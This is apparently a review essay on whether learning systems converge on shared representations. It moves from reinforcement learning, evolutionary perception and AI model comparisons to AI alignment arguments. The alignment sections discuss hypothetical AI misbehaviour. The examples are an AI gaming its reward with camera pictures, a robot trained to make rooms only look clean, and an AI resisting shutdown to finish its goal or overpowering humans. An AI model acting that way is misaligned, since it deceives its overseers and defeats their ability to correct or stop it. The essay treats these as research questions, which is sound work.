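All the tasks in these tests were simple divisions of a space that the researchers had chosen. In a richer world, the tasks also affect which coordinates a learner can find. Vafidis and colleagues accept that more varied tasks would bring out finer detail, so the hidden state isn't a fixed target that every learner approaches. They nevertheless suggest that everyday tasks could explain the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality. This is a large extrapolation from tests that used random lines to divide a space with two coordinates.

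### Preparing for every reward

If more goals narrow the choice of representations, the extreme case is an agent that must be ready for any reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines forward-backward representation learning, a leading attempt to build such an agent. The agent first learns from a record of moves in an environment, without any rewards. When it is later given a reward, it should be able to act optimally straight away.

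The method describes each combination of a state and an action with two lists of d numbers. The forward list F describes where the agent is likely to go next, and the backward list B describes the combination as somewhere to end up. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results estimates how often the agent will get from one combination to the other, compared with how common the second is in the data. When someone supplies a reward r, the agent averages the B lists, weighted by reward, to get a code for the goal:

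z = E[B(s, a) r(s, a)]

It then chooses the action whose F list gives the largest product with z.

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact version needs d to be at least the number of states times the number of actions. The grid has nine squares and four moves, so the lists need at least 36 numbers. With only 35, some pattern of rewards must get the same code as no reward at all, because 35 equations can't determine 36 unknowns. Multiplying all the rewards in that pattern by a million would leave the code at zero but make the true value of acting well a million times larger, so the error for some rewards can be as large as we like.

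An agent that has to be ready for any reward therefore can't save any space with this form of representation. In continuous environments, which have infinitely many states, an exact version would need infinitely long lists. Real systems use short lists, and their designers have to hope that the lists can handle the rewards people care about. That may be a reasonable bet, but whether a short representation is good then depends on which rewards are likely.

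A second difficulty is learning the F lists, because they depend on how the agent will behave, which in turn depends on the F lists. The standard proof that repeated updates settle on an answer therefore doesn't apply. In a world with three states and three actions, the method still hadn't reached the correct answer after 100,000 training steps, though Zheng and colleagues don't claim that it can never settle.

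Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, avoids this circularity by predicting the results of only the fixed behaviour that produced the data. The agent then improves on that behaviour once for each new reward. In the three-state world, the method reached its own target almost exactly within 40,000 steps. It beat the original on eight of ten sets of benchmark tasks. The average gain is given as 24% in the paper's abstract but as 1.4 times in the results table, which matches the average of the ratios for the ten sets.

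The improvement has two drawbacks. A single round of improvement may not produce the best behaviour, and the representation depends on the past behaviour that generated the data. Two agents in the same environment, preparing for the same rewards, could therefore learn different lists if they had behaved differently.

### Frogs, pools and fitness

A dispute about animal perception raises the same question. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark simulated evolution among creatures that perceive the world in different ways. They found that creatures whose perception is tuned to survival value can drive those with accurate perception to extinction. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, where an icon helps the user find a file without showing anything about how the computer stores it.

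A frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools, for example, gains nothing from telling apart pools that are too salty and pools that are too fresh, because both are equally bad for its eggs. If the frog can have only a few different perceptions, they should distinguish good pools from bad ones rather than levels of salt.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues formalized this as a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compare two creatures. The first estimates the true state of the world and acts on that estimate, while the second considers only the expected payoff. Suppose a red berry has a 40% chance of being ripe, with a payoff of 5, and a 30% chance of being each of two poisonous kinds, with a payoff of −10. The first creature concludes that the berry is ripe, since that is the most likely kind, and eats it. The second calculates an expected payoff of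 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4 and leaves it alone.

But this comparison is unfair to the truth-seeker, which keeps only its best guess. A creature that kept all three probabilities could calculate the −4. So the theorem is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but a much weaker one against having an accurate model that includes its own uncertainty.

The creature in the frog example also has only one goal. Hoffman and Singh (2012) saw no principled reason why serving more goals should make perception truer, but called the question open until someone modelled it. An argument for their side in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* suggests that the question matters. It uses the example of eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala, poison a hungry person, and are worth nothing to a koala that has eaten and wants to mate. If this is right, a single koala has several payoff functions, and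 its eyes have to serve all of them.

### Evolution with up to 2,000 goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) gave the frog a second need in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. The best fly larvae live in fresh water, so a frog that can't tell fresh pools from salty ones will go hungry. The researchers then repeated the earlier simulations with more goals.

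Berke and colleagues' world contains 11 resources in a fixed order, and each creature sees every resource as red or green. They count a creature's perception as accurate if each colour covers an unbroken stretch of the order. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings meet this standard. A goal is a list of payoffs for the 11 resources. The creature always knows which goal currently applies and picks the colour with the higher expected payoff, but it can't change how it sees the resources.

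With payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, a learner does better by giving the middle resources their own colour. The next table adds a goal with payoffs of 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 20, 15 and 10, and then another with the same payoffs in reverse order. Each entry is the average payoff from the better colour.

| Goal | Resources 4–8 in one colour, the rest in the other | Resources 1–5 in one colour, 6–11 in the other |
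|---|---|---|
| Payoff highest in the middle | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| Payoff highest near the top | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Payoff highest near the bottom | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| Total for the first two goals | 25.1 | 23.7 |
| Total for all three goals | 32.6 | 37.7 |

The colouring tuned to the first goal works best with one or two of these goals. With all three, the colouring that separates low from high works better, even though it is never the best possible for the first goal.

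Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of goals. In each simulation, 1,000 creatures evolved over 1,500 generations. Accurate perception became dominant in 8% of simulations with one goal, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Most of the accurate cases with one goal occurred only because the best resources happened to lie at one end.

In these simulations, having more goals favours an accurate sense of the order of the resources because each goal's payoffs depend on that order. Payoffs generally rise to a peak and fall away from it, so neighbouring resources have similar payoffs. If each goal's payoffs were shuffled at random, the order would no longer predict anything useful, and colouring neighbours alike would have no advantage, even for a learner with many goals.

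### One way of seeing for every goal

Hoffman's group could reply that a creature's perception might change whenever its goal does. A frog could perceive pools as good or bad for eggs in one season and as good or bad for hunting in the next, without ever perceiving salt. The results of Berke's group depend on the assumption that perception stays fixed when the goal changes, and that only the response can vary.

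They support the assumption with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. If knowledge can't change what we see, perhaps goals can't either. They accept that the assumption is deeply controversial and present their conclusion as conditional on it.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, offers a mathematical theory that yields both sides' results. A fixed encoding assigns each state of the world to one of a limited number of perceptions. Merging two states costs an amount proportional to the average squared difference between their values across tasks:

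σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

Here f is a task, which gives each state a value, and the average is over the tasks the creature faces. If no task distinguishes two states, the encoding can merge them without doing worse on any task. If tasks that the creature sometimes faces distinguish them, an optimal encoding with enough capacity must represent them differently.

Suppose pools are fresh, brackish or salty with equal probability. Brackish pools are worth 1 for laying eggs, fresh pools are worth 1 for finding food, and every other combination of pool and need is worth 0. With three perceptions, the frog should distinguish all three kinds of pool once it has both needs. With only two, it should merge fresh with salty if it looks for food less than half the time, and brackish with salty if it looks for food more than half the time.

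Dalla Riva calls the result "ecological" accuracy because it extends only to differences that matter for some task. With one task, it covers only the difference between Hoffman's good and bad pools, but with many tasks it approaches the full list of states, as far as the creature's capacity allows. Two species with different needs could therefore both perceive accurately in this sense and still notice different things.

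The experiments with networks rely on the same assumption. In the ten-task networks of Maziarka and colleagues, a shared encoder processed every image before the separate output stages. Vafidis and colleagues stress that all the tasks must constrain the representation at once. They say that networks that switch between tasks according to context typically don't form disentangled representations.

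General-purpose agents fall between these cases. An agent that already knows its goal can look only for what that goal requires, as someone searching for her keys ignores the titles on the bookshelf. An agent that has to store information before it knows its goal, like the caretaker with her note, has to prepare for all its possible goals. The pressure towards an accurate representation should therefore be stronger in what an agent stores for later than in what it attends to while working on a known task.

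### Comparing learners with each other

Most of these studies compare a learner's representations with the truth, not with other learners' representations. Accuracy implies some similarity, because if two networks both allow good estimates of a pear's ripeness and size, those estimates must nearly agree. The rest of the networks' activity can still be entirely different.

Two agents could be perfectly accurate about every reward, and so ready for all the same goals, yet have F and B lists that look nothing alike. Zheng and colleagues note that rotating all the lists in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged. Anyone who knows the rotation can easily translate between the two agents' lists, but a single number in one agent's list may not correspond to any single number in the other's.

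The simulations of Berke and colleagues come closest to comparing learners with different goals. Each simulation drew its own set of payoffs. With 2,000 goals per simulation, 82% of the million creatures in the final generations divided the resources near the middle, five on one side and six on the other. They disagreed about which half was red, but that is only a difference in labels, so creatures with different goals divided the resources in almost the same way. However, each had a large sample of goals from the same source, so their needs were very similar overall, and having only two colours left little room to differ.

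None of these studies trains separate agents on different rewards in one environment and then compares their internal activity. Such an experiment could train agents in a simulated building, some on one reward each and others on 50 each, with no two agents sharing a reward. Researchers could then measure how well a simple mapping predicts one agent's activity from another's on the same observations. As controls, they would also need pairs of agents trained on the same rewards from different random starting points, to show how much agreement is possible, and untrained agents, to show how much comes from the architecture. If the 50-reward agents matched each other no better than the single-reward agents did, the building or the architecture would explain any agreement better than the variety of their goals would.

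## Do large AI models converge on the same representations?

Most research that compares learned representations with each other, rather than with the truth, studies large AI models. Researchers give the same inputs to models with different designs and training, then check whether inputs that one model represents as similar are also represented as similar in the others. More capable models tend to have more similar representations. It is less clear what these representations have in common, or whether the similarity has anything to do with goals.

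### Comparing two networks

A network represents a picture or a sentence as a list of numbers. One network's list might have 768 numbers and another's 4,096, so researchers can't compare the lists entry by entry. Instead, they compare which inputs each network places close together.

| Picture | Position in model 1 | Position in model 2 | Nearest neighbour in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0 | 10 | Pine |
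| Pine | 1 | 9 | Oak |
| Fern | 5 | 0 | Pine |
| Van | 10 | 12 | Lorry |
| Lorry | 11 | 13 | Van |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both models. But the oak is closer to the fern than to the van in model 1, and much closer to the van in model 2. Across all ten pairs of the five pictures, the two models' distances are almost uncorrelated (−0.09).

Nearest-neighbour overlap measures the first kind of agreement. If N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, the score is the average over all items of

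|N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

With k = 1, the two models above score 1, the maximum. Whole-geometry measures also account for how far apart the items are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares the two models' full tables of similarities, and Procrustes distance measures how badly one model's points fit the other's after the best rotation. The correlation of −0.09 is a simple measure of this kind.

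### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) started the current debate when they claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks gradually recover the reality that produces them.

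Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. The models that did best on a range of new visual tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while weaker models varied more. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it represented similarly belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented similarly.

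The highest score was only 0.16. If each item has ten neighbours, the models share one or two of them on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement. Some of it probably comes from missing information, since a short caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and more detailed captions raised the scores.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about where convergence might end. It uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

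PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 10% of one-minute periods, and both occur in 5%. That is five times the 1% expected by chance, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of this ratio, is log 5. Some networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. The ideal solution for such a network represents each observation as a vector, and the inner product of two vectors equals the PMI of their observations, up to a constant. If a camera and a microphone each registered every event and never confused two of them, they would record the same frequencies, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities between events.

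Huh and colleagues accept that the argument holds strictly only if every sensor preserves all the information about the world. Real sensors don't; a camera, for example, can't record the sound of thunder. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated, and attributes the identical tables to this assumption about sensors.

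Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise further problems in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. The frequencies may differ between datasets, and lists of a few thousand numbers can't generally reproduce a table that covers billions of items. The argument also doesn't clearly apply to language models, which learn differently. The argument is best read as one idealised case in which convergence would occur.

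### Correcting for size

Larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first is width, the number of values in each representation. The similarity measure CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows as width increases relative to the number of inputs. The second is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

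Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

A raw score s of 0.40 looks impressive, but if τ is 0.36, the calibrated score is only about 0.06.

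Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. They calculated how closely each measure followed the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

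Neighbour overlap hardly changes because chance contributes so little to it. With ten neighbours per item and 1,024 items, two unrelated representations share about 1% of their neighbours, regardless of how many dimensions they have.

A further test showed that the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which claims only that capable models converge on the same neighbours. They present it as a refinement, because models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, and they note that their lack of evidence for global convergence doesn't disprove it.

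### Links and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other didn't. To separate these explanations, You, Jang and colleagues (2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*) used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

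In the example with five pictures, both trees link oak with pine, pine with fern, and van with lorry. The fourth link is fern to van in model 1 and oak to van in model 2, so the trees share three of their four links.

On the same benchmark, also with 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was above chance for every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size. It ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

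That conclusion needs some caution, because a high tree overlap could come largely from local agreement. When no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. In the example, the three shared links are the nearest-neighbour links, and the only link that joins the plants to the vehicles differs between the models.

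The second half of the study is more convincing. You et al. kept the same links but gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. The setting τ, which is unrelated to the threshold above, controls how sharply disagreement lowers the weight.

| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
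| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall is automatic, because a stricter setting penalises any mismatch more. But the advantage of larger models also faded at both scales as the setting became stricter. The same happened with 143 pairs of video and text models. Capable models therefore seem to differ mainly in distances, both between neighbours and across the tree.

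Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that whether this counts as convergence depends on what it means for two representations to be the same. If we allow any reversible linear transformation between them, a test with 1,024 pictures and 2,048 numbers per picture would match almost any two models, whatever they had learned. If we allow only rotations, reflections and shifts, distances must match exactly, and models with different widths and objectives will generally not match. Neighbour overlap sets a standard between these extremes.

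### Shared attributes with different weights

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation of why models agree more about which objects are neighbours than about the distances between them. They propose that a network represents an object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, plus some noise. A lemon might be "yellow" plus "sour" plus "fruit". It shares two of these attributes with a lime and only one with a canary, so models that weight them roughly equally will place the lemon nearer the lime, though they can still disagree about how much nearer.

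The weights a model gives to attributes can't vary without limit, because a model that weighted colour overwhelmingly would place the lemon next to the canary. According to Bangachev and colleagues, the weights can depend on the training objective. Goals could therefore affect them. For example, a dyer and a cook could recognise the same attributes but weight colour very differently.

They tested the idea on 30 representations from text, image and combined models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each list as a combination of a few features, here 32 to 128 out of 16,384. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the rewritten representations than between the originals, especially when one model worked with images and the other with text. Most exceptions were pairs of models that used the same kind of data. Subtracting each model's average representation also increased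 the overlap for every pair.

These results fit the account, but sparse autoencoders have known faults, such as features that combine several meanings. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, while leading language models have more than a trillion.

### What the shared states are about

Even if two networks' representations matched perfectly, the match wouldn't show what the representations mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to machine learning a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state occurs when an animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and occasionally be wrong, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Its correlations with the world don't determine which it represents, so finding the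 same state with the same correlations in two networks doesn't either.

One influential view is that an internal state's content depends on its function. For example, if an animal uses a state to avoid dogs, it is an error when a horse triggers that state. Evolution can give states such functions, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning can too. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what a network's internal states contribute to particular tasks and which later parts of the network use them.

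This objection mainly affects the claim that models are coming to represent reality itself. Two networks can still draw the same distinctions even if philosophers disagree about what those distinctions represent. But if what an internal state represents depends on how an agent uses it, similar geometry isn't enough to show that agents with different goals share a concept, because each may use the same state for a different purpose.

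### Shared data or shared needs?

Most of the models in these comparisons learned to predict or classify text and images that people produced. People chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions, so two models could have similar representations because their training data reflect the same human choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias among researchers, who often want AI to reason like people and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

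Some findings suggest that training data is a cause of the convergence. Bangachev and colleagues gave text models common English words and found that the models agreed more about frequent words than rarer ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how sampling errors usually shrink as data accumulates. Across all 435 pairs of representations in the study, agreement was also higher when the less trained model of the pair had seen more data. Neither result shows whether the agreement reflects the world or the way people write about it.

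Models with similar training objectives also align more closely, according to work by Ciernik and colleagues cited by Bangachev and colleagues. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions aligned especially well with language models, but less well after further training on the narrower task of classifying images.

Separating the two causes requires an experiment that changes the task but keeps the data the same. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how researchers can do this by giving the same examples different labels, so that one network might sort a set of pictures by colour and another by shape. These tasks are still very different from final goals. A network that sorts pictures doesn't choose actions or need money or energy, so its representations can't show what effect instrumental needs would have.

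### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are a better test of whether human language and photographs explain the agreement. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of which learned about molecules, materials or proteins. Some learned from the three-dimensional positions of atoms to predict energies and forces. Others learned from strings of characters that describe a molecule's atoms and how they are joined.

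For small molecules, models given strings and models given atomic positions had more similar representations than vision and language models had in the earlier work. This similarity can't come from captions or from people's taste in photographs. Representations in models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were almost twice as similar as those in the most similar of these pairs. Among models that predict the energies of materials, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to the best model's.

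However, the small molecules were a favourable case. They were all close to their most stable shapes, so a string listing their bonds nearly determines where the atoms are. The two kinds of model therefore received almost the same information in different forms, much as the idealised argument about cameras and microphones requires.

Training data still had a strong influence, and could matter more than architecture. An eSEN model trained on the materials dataset OMat24 was more similar to an EquiformerV2 model trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained on a different materials dataset, MPtrj. But when Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on larger molecules unlike most of their training data, models with the same architecture resembled each other instead. Nearly all the models performed badly on these molecules, yet their representations contained almost identical information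 about them, which suggests that models can agree because they fail to capture the same information.

The evidence for convergence also varies in quality. For materials, Edamadaka and colleagues compared each item's nearest neighbours across models, the kind of agreement that survived calibration for vision and language. For small molecules, they used distance correlation, which depends on all the distances between items, so a model's width can inflate it. They conclude that today's models are limited by their data and don't yet encode a universal structure of matter.

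These results weaken the explanation that models converge because of human culture, but they don't support the explanation that models converge because of instrumental goals. The models have different objectives, but all the objectives concern the structure or behaviour of matter, and chemists chose which substances to include. Similar problems and information are enough to explain why the models agree.

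One exception, relevant to agents with narrow goals, is MACE-OFF, a model trained on small organic molecules. It predicted the energies of such molecules well but represented them quite differently from the other accurate models. On a broader set of chemical problems, it did much worse than the model that the others most resembled. Huh and colleagues claim convergence only for systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a specialised system may do better with a shortcut that no other system shares.

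## What would shared concepts do for AI alignment?

Alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people want, would be easier, though far from solved, if the AI had concepts much like human ones. Researchers could look inside its world-model for the things they care about, and designers could state its goals in terms it already used. If its concepts were very different from ours, even a simple goal might be hard to convey.

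### Looking for diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates the difficulty with a machine meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. A model's ontology is the kinds of things it treats the world as containing. Diamond has a seemingly simple definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the designers might not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or they might know and still be unable to find it in the machine's model. Rewarding the machine for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could hold pictures up to its camera.

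Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about protons. The machine's model records each carbon atom as a "6" followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, so to get diamonds, they tell the machine to maximise the number of 6s with exactly four 6s on their lists. The LessWrong copy of *Ontology identification* describes what could happen when the machine finds evidence of nuclear physics. If it can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what its camera sees. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours.

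A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on counting. Nobody has found a general rule that would make a machine do the same. Such a rule would also have to settle questions of value. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the machine has to decide whether diamond made from it counts. The article compares this to deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose brains share many parts with ours. The machine could ask its programmers, but only if it could still identify them in its new model.

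This could happen long before an AI discovers new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Natural abstractions would make the problem much easier. If every good model of the world had a category for diamond, designers would only have to find that category again after each change. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem offers some support for this hope, since a natural latent carries over wherever the old and new models make the same predictions, but the theorem doesn't give designers a way to locate it in the new model.

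### Alignment by default

Wentworth applied this idea to human values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain that person's values, but they would be as hard to find there as in the actual body. So an AI can predict people perfectly without giving us a way to identify what they value. Trees would be just as hard to find in a molecular simulation, yet networks trained only to predict often represent "tree" simply, for example by the activity of one neuron. Wentworth argues that they do this because they can't track every molecule and so have to rely on natural abstractions.

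He expected something similar for human values, which he considered a property of people, as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal representation of those values.

The next step is to train a system on human feedback while giving it access to such a predictive model. Feedback is a rough guide to what people want, but if the model already represents human values, the system can score well by using that representation. This works only if the feedback is good enough that using the values helps the system score well, but not so good that the system can learn exactly how people produce it.

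Suppose people rate a cleaning robot after glancing at each room, and one room in a hundred looks clean but isn't. Fifty ratings will probably include no such room, so a robot that aims for clean rooms scores as well as one that aims for rooms that look clean. Five thousand ratings will include about 50 such rooms, and the robot that aims for appearances will then score better. More training data therefore makes the outcome worse. Wentworth warned that any amount of data might be either too little or too much.

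He gave this second step a 10–20% chance of success if the first one worked, and the whole path about 10%. He thought the most likely failure was that training would shape the system to look as if it did what people wanted. If the path worked, the AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values, and people could use the AI to help design its successors.

Wentworth later became more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, giving this at least an 85% chance, but less confident that human values themselves are. For instance, a child's health could be a natural abstraction even if there were no natural way to summarise everything parents want.

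In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considered what would follow if natural abstraction failed completely. People couldn't reliably convey their values, or even ordinary instructions, to an AI. An AI that wanted to keep humans around might replace them with something that needed fewer resources and fitted its own concept of "human". Wentworth gave this view of AI concepts a 10–20% chance of being basically right, and thought that if it were, 99% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

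He also said he didn't expect today's style of training to point an AI reliably at any chosen goal. He would rather find the part of an AI that searches for plans and give it a new target. *Convergence of abstractions*, a page from a research group's wiki, describes a related approach in which designers would build a fairly simple optimiser around a world-model and direct it at the model's representation of human values. The page adds that this is far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence. Both approaches need shared concepts and a way to make an AI act on the right one.

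### Which concepts would an agent need?

Instrumental pressure favours some human concepts over others. An agent that gathers resources has to predict how much power a dam will produce, how much weight a steel beam will bear and whether anyone will try to stop it, so it would do badly without concepts for energy, materials and the behaviour of others. A concept of sincere apology would be useful to it only if apologies affected its plans.

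Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar distinction in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thought an AI might well have a recognisable concept of an electron. He expected less agreement about concepts involving possible actions, and much less about "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on how much effort it takes that mind. An AI might instead sort problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them.

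Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. Happiness and pain, for example, are states of the people who care about them. Another reader, Martin Randall, pointed out that this comment was milder than Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If Yudkowsky's milder view is right, agreement among AI models about molecules or photographs is weak evidence that they would share our concept of a good life.

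Lucius Bushnaq replied that an agent that has to predict people will need to represent their values, whether or not those values are reflective. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do. Even ideals that people can't express clearly would be useful to a predictor, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes.

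This argument is strong for agents that depend on people. A con artist has to know what his victim hopes for, and an AI that bargains with governments has to know what they won't give up. But an agent's model only has to be accurate enough for the predictions it needs. A supermarket can forecast Mother's Day flower sales without knowing much about mothers. An agent powerful enough to ignore human resistance would have even less reason to study what people value.

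An accurate model of someone's values isn't enough for alignment. The con artist uses what he knows about his victim's hopes to take her money. Bushnaq saw little reason to expect an AI's own values to resemble the human values in its model, but he thought researchers who learned to read the model could get a decent description of human values from it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand human concepts without being motivated by them. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that these concepts are more likely to shape its motives if it learns them early. Today's systems learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early in their development. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't point our ancestors' motives directly at a concept like genetic fitness. This is a reason for some optimism about systems trained on human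 text, but that optimism depends little on instrumental convergence. An agent that learned only by gathering resources might acquire "honesty" late, as a way to predict which people keep their promises.

### Rivals with the same map

If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, two agents can agree completely about how the world works and still have different goals. Wanting the same means to those goals can even make them rivals. A farmer and a miner can divide land peacefully if one wants the soil in the valley and the other wants the copper in the hills. They are more likely to quarrel over the district's only lorry, because both can use it.

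Trade may settle the quarrel. Suppose the farmer owns the lorry, and a day's use is worth 6 units to her and 10 to the miner. Any price between 6 and 10 leaves both better off. Shared concepts help because both women know what "a day's use of the lorry" means and can tell whether the other has kept the agreement.

Now suppose the miner could take the lorry by force and lose only 2 units in doing so. She has no selfish reason to pay the farmer more than 2 units for it, and the farmer might accept that because she would otherwise get nothing. The farmer ends up at least 4 units worse off than if she had kept the lorry, even though the two still understand each other perfectly. In the catastrophe Wentworth describes in his 2024 post, people are in the farmer's position, with almost no bargaining power against a far more capable AI unless it already cares about their interests.

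### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell suggested that instrumental convergence might also make AI safer. Suppose someone's only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But she can't let it melt while she is out buying cocoa powder, because she still needs it to bake the cake. An instrumental goal, such as buying the cocoa powder, comes with an unstated condition that pursuing it mustn't ruin the rest of the plan.

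A chef in a busy restaurant has to be more careful, because she doesn't know what customers will order next and other chefs are working beside her. So she leaves the counters clear and puts the eggs where her colleagues will look for them. Money, clean plates and free counter space are useful for nearly every dish, but she keeps them available for everyone instead of hoarding them.

Wentworth and Lorell think that pursuing a goal only as a means resembles *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that lets people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. They propose building an AI that has no final goal and treats all its goals as the chef treats a cake. If most people's plans depend on the same few means, an AI that kept those means available would rarely get in anyone's way. It would need only concepts such as energy, space and money, not a full account of human values. Those concepts are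 among the ones that instrumental pressure is most likely to favour, so the proposal is attractive if Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts.

Max Harms, a researcher who comments online as Raelifin, objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that they might not treat a taxi driver across town so well. He predicted that an AI with only convergent subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that such an AI would build these things only where they didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave them available for others to use.

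Harms found this helpful and liked the idea, but he still doubted that such constraints would work. They could be so strict that the AI can't do anything useful, or so loose that they leave loopholes. He thinks a corrigible AI avoids this problem because it can ask the person in charge when it is unsure. He proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, as he discussed in an interview with Robert Wiblin. An AI that also had the goal of curing cancer, for instance, would have an instrumental reason to resist being switched off before it had finished.

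Other readers pointed out that keeping a kitchen useful for chefs doesn't keep it liveable for cockroaches. People might be in the cockroaches' position if they valued things that few other plans required. An AI could leave plenty of land and energy for everyone and still build over a family's graves. Conflict is another difficulty, since an army that left its supplies where everyone could use them would be supplying its enemy. And an agent strong enough to disregard everyone else could carry out its own plans without leaving room for theirs.

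These objections don't refute the claim about cakes and cocoa powder, since an agent does have reason to protect the other parts of its own plan. But it would need a further motive to protect strangers' plans, and designers would have to build that motive in. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal may make the motive easier to specify, but it doesn't explain why an AI would have it. They suggest testing the idea by training a system alongside many copies of itself on a wide range of tasks.

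### Questioning an agent about its model

Before letting an agent act, designers may also want to know what it expects to happen. Richens and colleagues note that access to an agent's world-model could help people predict its behaviour in safety-critical settings. An inspector could use the researchers' either-or questions to find the probability that a plant-control system assigns to a valve sticking, and compare it with engineering records.

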